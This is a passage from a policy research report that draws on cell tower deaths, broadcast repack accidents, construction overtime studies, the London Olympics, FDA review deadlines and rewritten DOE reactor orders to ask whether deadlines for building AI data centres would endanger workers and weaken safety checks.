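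AT&T said it required contractors to follow safety rules, and that deaths had fallen even as carriers kept making expensive upgrades. It had no deaths on its jobs in 2011. Some people in the industry credited better safety practices for the decline, while others thought the recession had reduced tower work and crews could do much of what remained from the ground.

### The 2013 rise

Tower worker deaths rose again in 2013. *Labor Dept. Warns of “Alarming” Rise in Cell Tower Deaths* (Breslow, 2014) reports that OSHA counted 13 that year, more than in the previous two years combined, and four more in the first five weeks of 2014. ProPublica attributed the rise partly to the "breakneck pace" of network upgrades, particularly Sprint's multibillion-dollar Network Vision project.

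Only one worker died on Sprint's jobs from 2003 to 2011, but RCR Wireless' *Cell Tower News* reports at least four deaths on towers with Sprint's service after the start of 2013. The two counts measure slightly different things, because a worker on a tower with Sprint's service may have been there for another carrier. Sprint had moved toward using turf vendors in 2010, so its subcontracting chain grew longer at about the same time as the work sped up.

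In November 2013, OSHA told its staff to inspect any active tower site they came across, because crews often finish a job before an inspector can find it. In early 2014, it wrote to mobile firms about deaths among subcontractors' employees, many of whom had no protection against falls. A year later, it asked the public for evidence on the causes and noted that accelerated timelines can lead to very long hours. OSHA had no comprehensive standard for tower construction, and in 2018 it was still consulting small firms about a possible one. Its count of deaths fell to 3 in 2015 and was 6 in 2016, according to ISHN's *Falls, structure collapses continue to claim lives in comm tower industry*. Stricter inspection or a fall in the amount of work may have contributed to the lower counts.

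### Moving television stations in 39 months

The television deadline came from an auction in which the FCC freed some television frequencies and sold them to mobile companies. Hundreds of the remaining stations then had to move to new channels, which usually meant changing the antenna. The 39-month period for the whole move began on April 13, 2017, according to OSHA's *FCC Broadcast Repack*, and ended in July 2020.

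A station that missed the deadline would have to go off the air, even if the delay was outside its control, according to Jackson, in *Broadcasters ask FCC to extend repacking deadline, cite tower crew shortage*. Before the auction, the National Association of Broadcasters, which represents the stations, commissioned a study of whether the schedule was feasible. The study found only 13 companies able to do the tower work and two suitable antenna manufacturers, and concluded that even under ideal conditions only 445 of up to 1,200 stations could move in time. The tower companies' association warned that the pressure to meet the deadline could lead to deaths. The mobile industry, which was waiting for the frequencies, called the schedule "fair and reasonable".

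More than 99 percent of the 987 stations moved by the deadline, over twice the study's estimate of how many could. Wireless Estimator's *Tower crews who had the ‘hard part’ in the nation’s successful repack* quotes FCC chairman Ajit Pai praising crews who had faced "labor shortages, unpredictable weather, and tight deadlines". The FCC gave the last few stations short extensions, which did not set back the mobile companies because none of those stations was in the way of their new networks.

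The deadline clearly sped up this work, because most stations had no commercial reason to change channels. It is harder to tell whether it also made the work more dangerous. Stations would have needed the same antenna changes under a longer deadline, and some accidents would probably have happened anyway. Measuring the deadline's effect would require knowing how many deaths came from doing the work in 39 months instead of, say, 60.

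At least four people died on these jobs, or one for every 247 stations. That death rate is far higher than in ordinary tower work. OSHA's 2018 estimates of 24,000 workers, four-person crews and 30 projects per crew a year imply about 180,000 jobs annually, or roughly one death per 26,000 jobs. But replacing a television antenna is a much bigger and riskier job than changing a phone antenna, because it can mean lifting several tons to the top of a 1,000-foot tower. The four deaths also came from only two accidents. Without the first, the rate would have been one death in 987 stations.

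### Miami Gardens and Fordland

The first accident happened on September 27, 2017, in Miami Gardens, Florida. A crew from Tower King II was using a gin pole, a temporary mast that workers attach to a tower to lift equipment above its top. The 160-foot mast broke loose and fell about 1,000 feet, pulling down three workers who had clipped their safety lines to it.

OSHA engineers Ayub and Ewing (2018) found in *Investigation of the September 27, 2017, Gin Pole Collapse* that the upper attachment between the mast and the tower was too weak. Stainless, the engineering firm that reviewed the lifting plan, had assumed that the upper and lower attachments were 70 feet apart, but they were about 12 feet apart. The closer the attachments are, the more force each must bear to keep the mast from tipping, just as a long pole is harder to hold upright with your hands close together. Stainless calculated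 a force of about 3,300 pounds at the upper attachment, while Ayub and Ewing calculated 13,000 to 15,000 pounds. The weaker chains could hold only about 14,600 pounds, although the industry standard requires attachments strong enough for five times the expected load.

A second check might have caught the problem, but nobody made one. A worker at the site chose the chains and slings using his own judgement. Tower King II never sent those details to Stainless, and Stainless never asked for them. OSHA fined Tower King II $12,934, but a review judge threw the citation out, as Inside Towers' *OSHA Ruling Thrown Out by Judge on Miami Tower Fatalities* reports. Tower King II had argued that it hired an engineer who got the loads wrong. One of the dead was the owner's stepson, so indifference to the crew is an unlikely explanation.

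The second accident happened on April 19, 2018, in Fordland, Missouri, where a crew was strengthening a 1,891-foot tower for new equipment. The tower collapsed while they were replacing diagonal braces about 105 feet up. When the crew heard strange noises, Steve Lemay, who owned the contracting firm, had sent the others down and stayed to look for the cause. He died, and four others had injuries that were not life-threatening.

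In *Investigation of the April 19, 2018, Communication Tower Collapse in Fordland, Missouri*, Ewing and Ayub (2018) blamed the collapse on the brace-replacement procedure provided by the consulting firm that designed the work. To remove a diagonal brace, the crew had to take out two bolts that also held a horizontal one. This doubled the unsupported length of the tower's legs from 5 to 10 feet and cut their strength from 865,000 pounds to 279,000, which was less than the 316,000-pound load from the tower's weight and the pull of its supporting cables.

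Neither report mentions the FCC's deadline or anyone rushing, and some details suggest that people were not rushing. At Fordland, the crew had waited a day for high winds to pass, and the consultant had finished its structural analysis 11 months earlier. At Miami Gardens, Stainless sent its review only a few days before construction began, which might suggest a tight schedule, but Tower King II had taken seven weeks to accept Stainless's proposal, so paperwork took up at least some of the time.

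The deadline's absence from the reports is weak evidence that it was harmless, because OSHA's engineers were investigating why steel and chains failed. They did not examine whether the consultants had too many television jobs to check their work properly, as the predicted shortage of specialists would suggest. After Fordland, TV Technology's *The Most Dangerous Job in America* (2018) called on the FCC to extend the deadline, but acknowledged that no one might ever be able to show that the schedule had played a role.

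### Commercial dates and the government date

The phone upgrades provide better evidence than the television move that time pressure contributed to deaths, although the pressure was commercial. There is sworn testimony about a refused extension in Cotton's case, and inspectors noted haste in other cases. For the television move, there are plausible warnings and two serious engineering errors, but no document connects either error to the deadline.

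The evidence does not show that government deadlines are safer, because the television move involved far fewer jobs than the phone upgrades and came after OSHA had increased its inspections and the industry had adopted a new safety standard. OSHA and the FCC also jointly warned crews about the hazards. EchoStar built its 5G network under FCC deadlines in the early 2020s, when tower deaths were at their lowest, so a public deadline does not inevitably bring a surge in deaths. But the low number of deaths might also reflect better training or less work by the other carriers.

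The cell tower cases show that crews would still be under pressure without a public deadline. They also show that relaxing a deadline may not help much if the extra time doesn't reach subcontractors. Data-centre developers will probably rely on subcontractors too, and most of the electricians and crane operators will never see the lease. If a government gives a developer three more months and the developer keeps them as a reserve, the crews still have to finish by the old date.

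## Injuries and defects when large construction projects are sped up

A builder whose project falls behind can finish late or try schedule compression, which means doing the same work in less time. A data centre takes years and many different trades to build, so research on large building sites is probably a better guide to the risks of building one than research on antenna work on towers.

### How builders save time

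*Schedule Compression Impact on Construction Project Safety* (Webb, Gao and Song, 2015) lists four common ways to speed up a project: overtime, extra crews, additional shifts, and doing tasks out of their planned order. Builders can also start construction before the design is complete. Each method could cause injuries or faulty work in a different way.

- Overtime. Tired people react slowly and miss things, such as a guard rail that someone has removed. The time saved also shrinks, since Thomas found in 1992 that productivity began to fall after three straight weeks of overtime.
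- Extra crews. A crowded floor puts more people under each other's loads, and newcomers don't yet know where the hazards are. Hanna and colleagues found in 2005 that overstaffing cut productivity by up to 41 percent.
- Evening and night shifts. The night crew may not know that the day crew left a cable live or a hole uncovered. Folkard and Tucker's 2003 review found that safety risks rose from the morning shift to the night shift, and rose further over successive nights.
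- Overlapping or reordered work. If a crew pours a foundation before the engineers know how heavy the equipment above it will be, the crew may have to break it up and start again.

Any of these methods can also leave too little time for inspections. Someone has to check the steel bars in a wall before the concrete covers them, and a site manager who is two weeks behind schedule may not want to wait three days for the inspector.

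Compressing a schedule also increases the total amount of work. Chang, Hanna and others studied American mechanical and sheet-metal projects in a 2005 paper cited by Webb and colleagues. They found that shortening a schedule by some percentage raised total working hours by about half that percentage. Cutting 20 percent off the schedule therefore adds about 10 percent more hours, and one would expect about 10 percent more injuries even if every hour were as safe as before.

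### What site managers think

Much of the research on schedule pressure consists of asking people in the industry for their opinions. Nepal, Park and Son (2006), in *Effects of Schedule Pressure on Construction Performance*, took questionnaires to 38 building sites in Singapore and got answers from 102 managers, engineers, coordinators and supervisors. They asked how much schedule pressure each person was under and how the site was doing on speed, productivity and quality, on a scale from 1 to 5.

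Quality scored an average of 3.64 under normal pressure and 3.15 under very high pressure. Differences in quality as large as those between the pressure levels would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent cutoff. Speed and productivity also scored lower under pressure, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

Among respondents under high or very high pressure, 67 percent agreed or strongly agreed that very high pressure leads to more defects. Only 31 percent agreed that it leads workers to cut corners, and 39 percent disagreed. Most respondents (79 percent) thought that a certain amount of pressure makes workers more productive. The survey did not include labourers, who would know more about which corners they cut.

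The survey also can't separate the effects of haste from those of bad management. Nepal and colleagues defined high pressure as being behind schedule or having the deadline brought forward, but a badly run site would tend to be late and produce poor work even if nobody hurried. Most of the subcontractors' engineers and supervisors who reported pressure blamed the main contractor for slow approvals and out-of-date information. The survey did not measure safety, because the researchers believed safety depended on speed, quality and productivity.

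Han and colleagues (2014) studied accidents using a computer simulation based on data from one construction site. In the simulation, delays and faulty work create pressure to go faster, which undermines safety. ISHN's *Deadlines can erode safety and promote risk taking* reports that the two most important factors for safety were how well managers controlled delays and rework (work that crews have to redo). This is a plausible account of how one mistake can lead to another. But the researchers chose which factors could affect which, and a single site is a weak basis for estimating how many accidents pressure causes elsewhere.

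More recent research is mostly similar. Neale and Gurmu (2021), in *Production pressures in the building sector of the construction industry*, reviewed the literature and blamed the pressure on the industry's failure to sensibly balance productivity and safety. Oswald, Sherratt and Smith (2019), in *Managing production pressures through dangerous informality*, studied how people on one project coped with pressure by departing from the formal rules. Neither paper gives an injury rate for rushed work comparable with the rate for unhurried work.

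### Injury records from Denver's airport

The construction of Denver International Airport in the early 1990s produced much better data, because one insurance plan covered every contract and an on-site clinic helped ensure that workers reported injuries. *Risk Factors for Injury Among Construction Workers at Denver International Airport* (Lowery, Borgerding and colleagues, 1998) analysed 2,843 contracts and 4,634 paid injury claims. It treated a high share of overtime in a contract's payroll as a sign of schedule pressure.

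Lowery and colleagues found that contracts with more than 20 percent overtime had 57 percent more minor injuries per hour worked than contracts with none, after adjusting for type of work, company size and other factors. The margin of error was wide, from 13 to 117 percent. They found no link between overtime and injuries serious enough to make someone miss work.

The researchers suggest this may be because people earning high overtime wages were reluctant to stay at home when hurt. If so, some serious injuries were recorded as minor, and the true effect of overtime is smaller than measured for minor injuries and larger for serious ones. The researchers also knew only how much overtime each contract used, so they could not tell whether the people who got hurt were the ones working overtime.

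Being new to the job was a clearer danger. Serious injuries fell from 8.3 per 200,000 hours (roughly a year's work for 100 people) in the first quarter of a contract's duration to 4.0 in the last. Part of the fall came from a change in the work, but insurers' estimates of its danger fell by only 22 percent. If a last-minute rush were the main danger, the injury rate should have risen toward the end. Contracts that lasted a month or less had the highest rate, at 15.7.

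A developer that hires new firms for a final push, instead of using overtime, avoids tiring its existing workers, but many people on the site will then be in their first weeks there. Judging by the Denver figures, that could cause more serious injuries than moderate overtime would.

At the airport, firms two levels below the main contractor had about half its rate of serious injuries, after the researchers adjusted for the subcontractors' riskier work. This differs from the cell towers, where long chains of subcontractors seemed to make the work more dangerous. But small and medium-sized firms at the airport did worse than large ones, and those with 20 to 49 employees had 2.5 times the serious injury rate of those with at least 250. So a subcontractor's size and competence may matter more than its place in the chain.

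### Long hours and injuries

Matre, Skogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours*, pooled research on long hours in all kinds of work. They began with about 10,000 papers and kept 22 that met their standards. The table gives their main results, which exclude studies they rated at high risk of bias. Incidents include injuries, accidents and near misses, and a relative risk of 1.24 means 24 percent more of them.

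| Hours compared | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 8 a day, against 8 or fewer | 0.93 | 0.72–1.19 |
| More than 12 a day, against 8 or fewer | 1.24 | 1.11–1.40 |
| Any overtime, against none | 1.08 | 0.75–1.55 |
| 41–48 a week, against 35–40 | 1.02 | 0.92–1.13 |
| 49–54 a week, against 35–40 | 1.02 | 0.97–1.07 |
| More than 55 a week, against shorter weeks | 1.24 | 0.98–1.57 |

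The results suggest that moderate overtime does little harm and that very long days and weeks are more dangerous, but Matre and colleagues rated their certainty as low. The figure for 12-hour days comes from three studies, and the one for overtime comes from a single study of nurses. The Denver paper was the only one of the 22 devoted to construction. Matre and colleagues rated it at high risk of bias, so none of the figures in the table come from a study of building workers alone.

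Surveys of American workers have found a stronger link with overtime. *The impact of overtime and long work hours on occupational injuries* (Dembe et al., 2005) followed 10,793 people in many occupations and found a 61 percent higher rate of injury and illness in jobs with overtime, after adjusting for age, sex, occupation, industry and region. *Long workhours, work scheduling and work-related injuries among construction workers* (Dong, 2005) found that construction workers who worked overtime had roughly twice the odds of injury. Both papers used the same long-running national survey, so their results aren't independent. People with a lot of overtime may also do more dangerous tasks than others with the same job title.

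Webb and colleagues compared whole projects, using 52 responses to a questionnaire in Houston. Overtime was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of a project having at least one injury serious enough that American employers must record it. Extra crews, shift work and out-of-order tasks had no clear effect, but respondents reported only whether a project had used extra crews or changed the order of tasks, not how much.

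The Houston sample was also very small. Only 15 of the projects had any injuries, and the estimate that industrial projects had 18.6 times the injury odds of other projects is hard to believe. Still, projects that required workers to have a minimum level of experience had almost 90 percent lower odds of an injury, which fits the Denver data.

At a dam site in Ethiopia in 2018, people who worked more than 48 hours a week had 2.4 times the odds of injury, according to *Factors Associated with Occupational Injury among Hydropower Dam Construction Workers*. Those who reported job stress had 3.5 times the odds, and those who could not read had 3.6 times the odds of those with a college education. Long hours were one of several risk factors, and the people who worked them may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

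Suppose a builder cuts 20 percent off a schedule by running shifts of more than 12 hours, total hours rise by 10 percent, and each hour is 24 percent more dangerous. The project would have roughly 36 percent more injuries (1.10 × 1.24 ≈ 1.36), or 136 instead of 100. This estimate may be too high, because some of the research behind the 24 percent may count incidents per shift, and a long shift has more hours in which something can go wrong. It may also be too low, because it leaves out the effects of crowding and newcomers.

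### How many projects run late

A deadline creates more pressure when more builders are in danger of missing it. *Critical Factors Affecting Schedule Performance* (2006) reports that more than 40 percent of Indian construction projects were running late, by one month to 21 years. In the Singapore survey, 75 of the 93 people who described their schedule pressure called it high or very high, meaning that the project was late or had lost some of its time. Several of them worked on the same sites, so the figure is not a share of projects, but it suggests that being behind schedule was normal.

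If lateness is this common, a hard deadline would tempt a large share of developers to cut corners, because many projects would be close enough to the date that skipping a test or working night shifts for a month could decide whether they met it. Deadlines based on bidders' own optimistic promises would make this worse.

### Olympic deadlines

An Olympic opening date is about as firm as a construction deadline can be, since the host can't pay a fee and open six months later. If a firm deadline were enough to make construction deadly, every Games should have a bad safety record.

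Reported construction deaths vary widely between Olympic Games. Corporate Risk Systems (2015), a safety blog, lists 14 for Athens in 2004, one for Sydney in 2000, one for Barcelona and none for London in 2012. These counts are not official, and the blog gives the wrong year for the Barcelona Games. It also doesn't explain how the 14 people in Athens died or give working hours for the Games before London, which may have involved very different amounts of building. Even so, a fixed opening date can hardly explain why Athens had more deaths than Sydney, because both Games had a fixed date.

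Construction for the London Olympics had much better accident figures. Lawrence Waterman ran health and safety for the Olympic Delivery Authority, the public body in charge of the building work. In Science in Parliament (2012), he reported 125 reportable accidents in more than 80 million hours worked. He estimated that at the industry's 2005 rates there would have been about 500 accidents and three deaths. HSL, the laboratory of Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts the accident rate at 0.16 per 100,000 hours, compared with 0.55 for the building industry and 0.21 for all industries. HSE's own count, published in October 2011, gives a slightly higher rate of 0.18, based on 122 reports it had received for 66 million hours.

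The absence of deaths could have been luck, since a site with three expected deaths has about a 5 percent chance of having none. The accident count is stronger evidence, because chance could not plausibly turn 500 accidents into 125. *Construction injury rates may exceed national estimates* (Glazner, Borgerding and colleagues, 1998) reports three deaths in 31 million hours of work on Denver's airport. The same rate would have meant about eight deaths in London, though the projects were in different countries and almost two decades apart.

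### What London did differently

Bolt, Haslam and colleagues, in *Pre-conditioning for success*, studied the reasons for London's record. They interviewed senior people from the Delivery Authority, its contractors and the regulator, and sat in on meetings where six project teams reviewed their work.

The construction schedule for the London 2012 Olympics had plenty of slack. Site work began in October 2005, and the main construction ended in the summer of 2011, about a year before the Games. The managers wanted to finish early because they had learned that earlier hosts usually fired the whole executive team about a year before the opening, when completion looked doubtful. With years to prepare, they could protect their jobs by planning well. Some interviewees thought the immovable deadline had helped, because nobody wasted time discussing whether to change it.

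The Delivery Authority also kept close control of safety. Its contracts made safety a requirement for contractors and their subcontractors. It hired a consortium, which had around 600 people at its peak, to manage the work, and the consortium's pay depended partly on whether it carried out the agreed safety monitoring. AT&T, in contrast, had left the safety entries in its tower contracts blank.

Some of the safety gains came from the design. The first design for the cycling arena had a steel roof that would have required a lot of work at height. The designers replaced it with a net of cables that crews could assemble on the ground and lift into place with hydraulic jacks. This was safer and cost less, but a builder can only make such a change before construction starts, which is a good reason not to start too soon.

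Managers also tried to find problems before anyone got hurt. Workers and supervisors filed more than 10,000 near-miss reports, about 80 for every reportable accident. HSL describes surveys of safety attitudes that drew almost 10,000 responses from 20 companies. The regulator got involved soon after London won the Games, assessed the Delivery Authority's plans early, and then inspected samples of the work to check that people were following them.

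This evidence is limited because Bolt and colleagues studied a success, mostly asked the people responsible for it, and did not try to measure how much each factor contributed. The regulator paid for the research, which presents the regulator's approach favorably. London also had exceptional public attention and contractors who sent some of their best staff.

The athletes' village had to open for the same Games as the main park, but its accident rate was higher in the last three months of 2010, when work was near its peak. Something other than the opening date must explain the difference.

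### Speed or poor planning

Hinze and Parker (1978) interviewed construction superintendents and compared how often people got hurt on their jobs. They report in *Safety* that the safest superintendents were the ones whose bosses rated them best at meeting costs and schedules. If speed itself caused most injuries, we would expect the opposite. Some of the safest superintendents may have had easier projects, and a boss may rate a manager highly on everything after a job without accidents. But the result makes sense if good planning prevents both delays and injuries.

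Speeding up a project probably does some harm on its own when it means working days of more than 12 hours or weeks of more than 55 hours. The best estimate is that such hours lead to about a quarter more incidents, though this is uncertain. Many of the other dangers come from how managers organise the work, such as bringing in inexperienced people, hiring weak firms or building from an unfinished design. London's accident rate was less than a third of the industry's despite a fixed deadline, which suggests that organisation can matter more than whether there is a deadline.

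A deadline can still cause harm by making good planning harder. London had seven years between winning the Games and hosting them, but Order 14141 would have given a data-centre developer six months from selection to the start of construction. A developer might well break ground before finishing the design. If a late start meant losing the site under the lease, starting too soon would be the rational choice, and the crews would later have to redo work and rush.

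Governments also have less control over AI sites than the Delivery Authority had over the Olympic Park. The authority was the client, so it chose the contractors, paid them and could refuse a dangerous design. At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy planned to be only the landlord, and the developer would hire the builders. A landlord can easily put a deadline in a lease, but it would need a large staff to supervise the work as closely as the authority did.

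## Safety officials working to a deadline: drug reviews and test reactors

A government that relies on inspectors to catch skipped tests assumes they have time to look. A public deadline can take that time away, because the officials who check a project often work for the government that promised it.

In the earlier worked example, a developer whose inspector caught half of all skipped tests would run the power test only if the penalty for getting caught exceeded $40 million. If the inspector is also in a hurry and catches only a quarter, an attempt to skip the test succeeds three times in four, with an expected gain of $45 million and an expected cost of $15 million. The penalty would then have to exceed $120 million, three times as much as before.

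The deadlines in President Trump's 2025 permitting order apply to agencies, so how officials check safety under deadlines matters for American data centres. The longest record of such checks comes from drug reviews, and a recent one comes from a programme to start up experimental nuclear reactors.

### Deadlines for drug reviews

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must send its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the drug is safe and effective enough to be sold. In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for these reviews, and critics complained that it approved drugs too slowly. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies began to pay fees that the FDA could spend on more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to meet deadlines for its reviews.

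The FDA has six months to review "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. For other drugs, it had 12 months at first and 10 months from 1997. The FDA promises to reach a decision on time in 90 percent of cases, though no law requires it to meet the deadline, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, which benefits patients who need the drugs.

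Once a review has missed its deadline, further delay does no extra damage to the FDA's record, so reviewers have much less reason to hurry, as with a cliff penalty. Missed deadlines also threaten the FDA's budget, because Congress has to renew the fee programme every few years and the agency could lose tens of millions of dollars if it kept missing its goals. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that this loss would be certain, measurable and quick, while the damage to the FDA's reputation from a bad approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. A developer deciding whether to skip a test faces much the same imbalance.

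The FDA can meet the deadline safely by rejecting an application, because a rejection also counts as a decision. The company then has to do more work.

To see whether review deadlines changed the FDA's behaviour, Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting for a decision. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, this chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the deadlines existed, there was no such peak in the sixth month.

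For other drugs, the peak was in the twelfth month until 1997 and moved to the tenth when the deadline did. The drugs themselves are unlikely to explain a peak that moves with the deadline, so the deadlines clearly affected when officials acted.

### The dispute over drug safety

Whether the rush made drugs less safe is much more controversial. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14 percent of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. They counted a safety problem as severe if the FDA added a black-box warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label, or if the drug left the market for safety reasons.

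The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, also objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. In the data Carpenter and his co-authors used, only about 28 percent did. The two sides therefore disagreed about which drugs had caused trouble and which ones the FDA had approved near a deadline.

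Carpenter later published corrected figures, described in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. In the new figures, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved soon before deadlines had severe problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others.

The correction left a large gap, but the percentages are based on about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Disagreement over a few warnings could therefore change the result considerably. If four of the 13 drugs were wrongly included, for example, the first group's rate would fall from 15 percent to 10.

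In the 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues tried again with 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, the company's experience and the year. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The standard errors imply plausible ranges of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

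Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the end of the review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. The label tells doctors what dose to give and which patients should avoid the drug. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines encouraged a rush to finish labels. The researchers also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed before the deadlines existed. A data-centre inspector would face the same difficulty, because the tests of a whole site also come last.

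FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected these results in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that the 2012 paper contains clear errors and leaves out obvious differences between drugs. In their corrected data, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. A similar team, Schick, Miller and colleagues, later studied the FDA's internal records on 219 drugs and found no link between the timing of the review and later black-box warnings or withdrawals (*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, 2017).

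The FDA's economists had the best records, but the agency also had a stake in the answer. A team led by Nicholas Downing, a doctor at a Boston hospital, studied 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that drugs approved near their deadlines had significantly more safety problems. Unlike the FDA's economists, Downing's team counted the FDA's public safety notices, which made up 59 of its 123 events, and included drugs made from living cells. Those differences may explain why only Downing's team found a link.

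None of these studies can fully rule out that difficult drugs take longer to review. Reviewers can approve an easy drug early, but they may need until the last week for one with a worrying side effect. Drugs approved near the deadline would then have more problems even if nobody hurried. Adjusting for the disease and for priority status removes only part of this difference.

Another comparison seems to favour the FDA. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. But the law funded extra staff as well as setting deadlines. The added reviewers may have improved the typical review even if work done in the last weeks before a deadline got worse.

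### Approvals before the holidays

Officials also seem to rush to meet dates when there is no penalty for missing them. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia over more than three decades. December accounted for 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent in the other countries, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. American officials also approved about 45 percent more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods.

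A smaller surge came in the week before Thanksgiving, but only in the United States, and another came before Lunar New Year, but only in Asia. Cohen and colleagues found no formal year-end quota in any country they studied. The FDA's budget year ends in September, so a rush to impress Congress with annual totals should have come then. The researchers conclude that officials want to finish pending work before a natural break.

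Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported side effects than comparable drugs, in both the United States and Europe. The European estimate is statistically strong, while the American one is only borderline. The difference was larger in years when December's share of approvals was unusually high, which would be expected if heavier workloads led to more rushed reviews.

Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

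- Regulators might save the hardest drugs for the end of the year. But December's drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they acted on the body.
- Companies might time their riskiest applications to reach a tired reviewer. They would then send ordinary applications in February and priority ones in June, but drugs submitted on that schedule had no more side effects than others.
- December's drugs might simply have more users, and so more reports. In the American data, the excess remained after an adjustment for how widely patients used each drug.

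Reports of side effects are still a rough measure, because doctors don't report many of them and a report does not prove that the drug caused the side effect. This weakens the paper's estimate of deaths, which starts with 77 December approvals a year in the United States and the European Union and about 1,200 reports per drug. An extra 20 percent is roughly 18,500 reports, and if 7.6 percent of them involve deaths, the rush leads to about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions give figures as high as 9,000.

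Cohen and colleagues also could not measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are usually too cautious, a quicker review could save more people than it harms. But the right amount of caution is unlikely to fall every December. One remedy Cohen and colleagues suggest is to check drugs approved in a rush again in January, before they go on sale.

The December surge suggests that a target date in a public AI deal could lead a permit office to finish its pending applications by that date, even if developers ignore it.

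### Three reactors by July 4

In Executive Order 14301, signed on May 23, 2025, President Trump told the Department of Energy to approve at least three experimental reactors. The goal was for all three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026, the country's 250th birthday. The American Nuclear Society's *The deadline arrives* (2026) calls the date a stretch goal, and no company would lose anything by missing it.

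The schedule was still very short, with just over a year for the department to choose the companies, review their designs and oversee construction. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, said that research reactors typically take at least two years to build once construction starts (Brumfiel, 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*).

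In August 2025, the Department of Energy chose 11 projects from about ten companies for its new Reactor Pilot Program. It offered them no money, but a quicker route to approval than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent body that normally licenses commercial reactors. The department has long had the power to approve its own research reactors, and the program extended that power to private designs, including some outside its laboratories.

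Supporters had reasonable arguments for this route. Michigan Public's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries* quotes Isaiah Taylor, head of the start-up Valar Atomics, as saying that the NRC was not built for research and that engineers have to run reactors to learn from them. Jordan Bramble, who heads another start-up, Antares, pointed to the department's decades of experience with prototypes. The reactors were also small, which limits how bad an accident could be.

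### The rewritten safety orders

The Department of Energy governs its reactors partly through internal directives called orders. Unlike federal regulations, these can be changed without public comment, though the department has normally published them. Over the autumn and winter of 2025, officials rewrote more than a dozen orders and shared them with the companies but not the public.

NPR, the American public radio network, obtained copies, and its reporter Brumfiel found that the department had cut more than 750 pages and kept about a third of the original text. The deepest cuts were to security, where seven directives totaling more than 500 pages became a single 23-page order.

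Page counts are a crude measure, because a short rule can be stricter than a long one. The details tell us more:

- Radiation. The old orders required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA, even when doses were already below the legal limit. The new ones dropped it. They also raised the dose a worker can receive before the department must open an accident investigation.
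- Responsibility. Operators no longer have to assign an engineer to each critical safety system.
- Security. Detailed requirements for firearms training and emergency drills went, as did limits on guards' working hours. Chapters on physical barriers became bullet points.
- Water. The old text prohibited most radioactive discharges into public sewers, while the new one says that operators should avoid them. The duty to protect water supplies with the best available technology disappeared.

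Without ALARA, builders could use less concrete shielding and workers could work longer shifts, according to Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer. The legal dose limits would still apply. Huff thought ALARA was worth reconsidering because regulators had often applied it too strictly, but she called the changes as a whole a clear loosening that should have been debated publicly. Emily Caffrey, who studies radiation safety at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agreed that ALARA cost companies money but did not think it had been a serious problem.

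Some of the cuts may not have saved time. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman, said that companies had known from detailed rules how to comply, and that a vaguer text could leave them less sure what to do. Campbell worried that companies would follow the looser order on discharges and break the Clean Water Act, which still applies.

The department said it was committed to the highest standards of safety and the regulations it removed were unnecessary. About a month after Brumfiel's report, it published the new orders and told NPR about them in response to a records request. It described the copies companies had received as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining standards. But *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (NPR, 2026) notes that the copies NPR saw in January were marked "Approved" on their covers and had no sign that they were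 drafts.

The most persistent critic was Edwin Lyman, who works on nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. In the group's *Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives by Department of Energy* (2026), he argued that the old principles included lessons from Chernobyl and Fukushima, and warned that the vague new standards would be hard to enforce.

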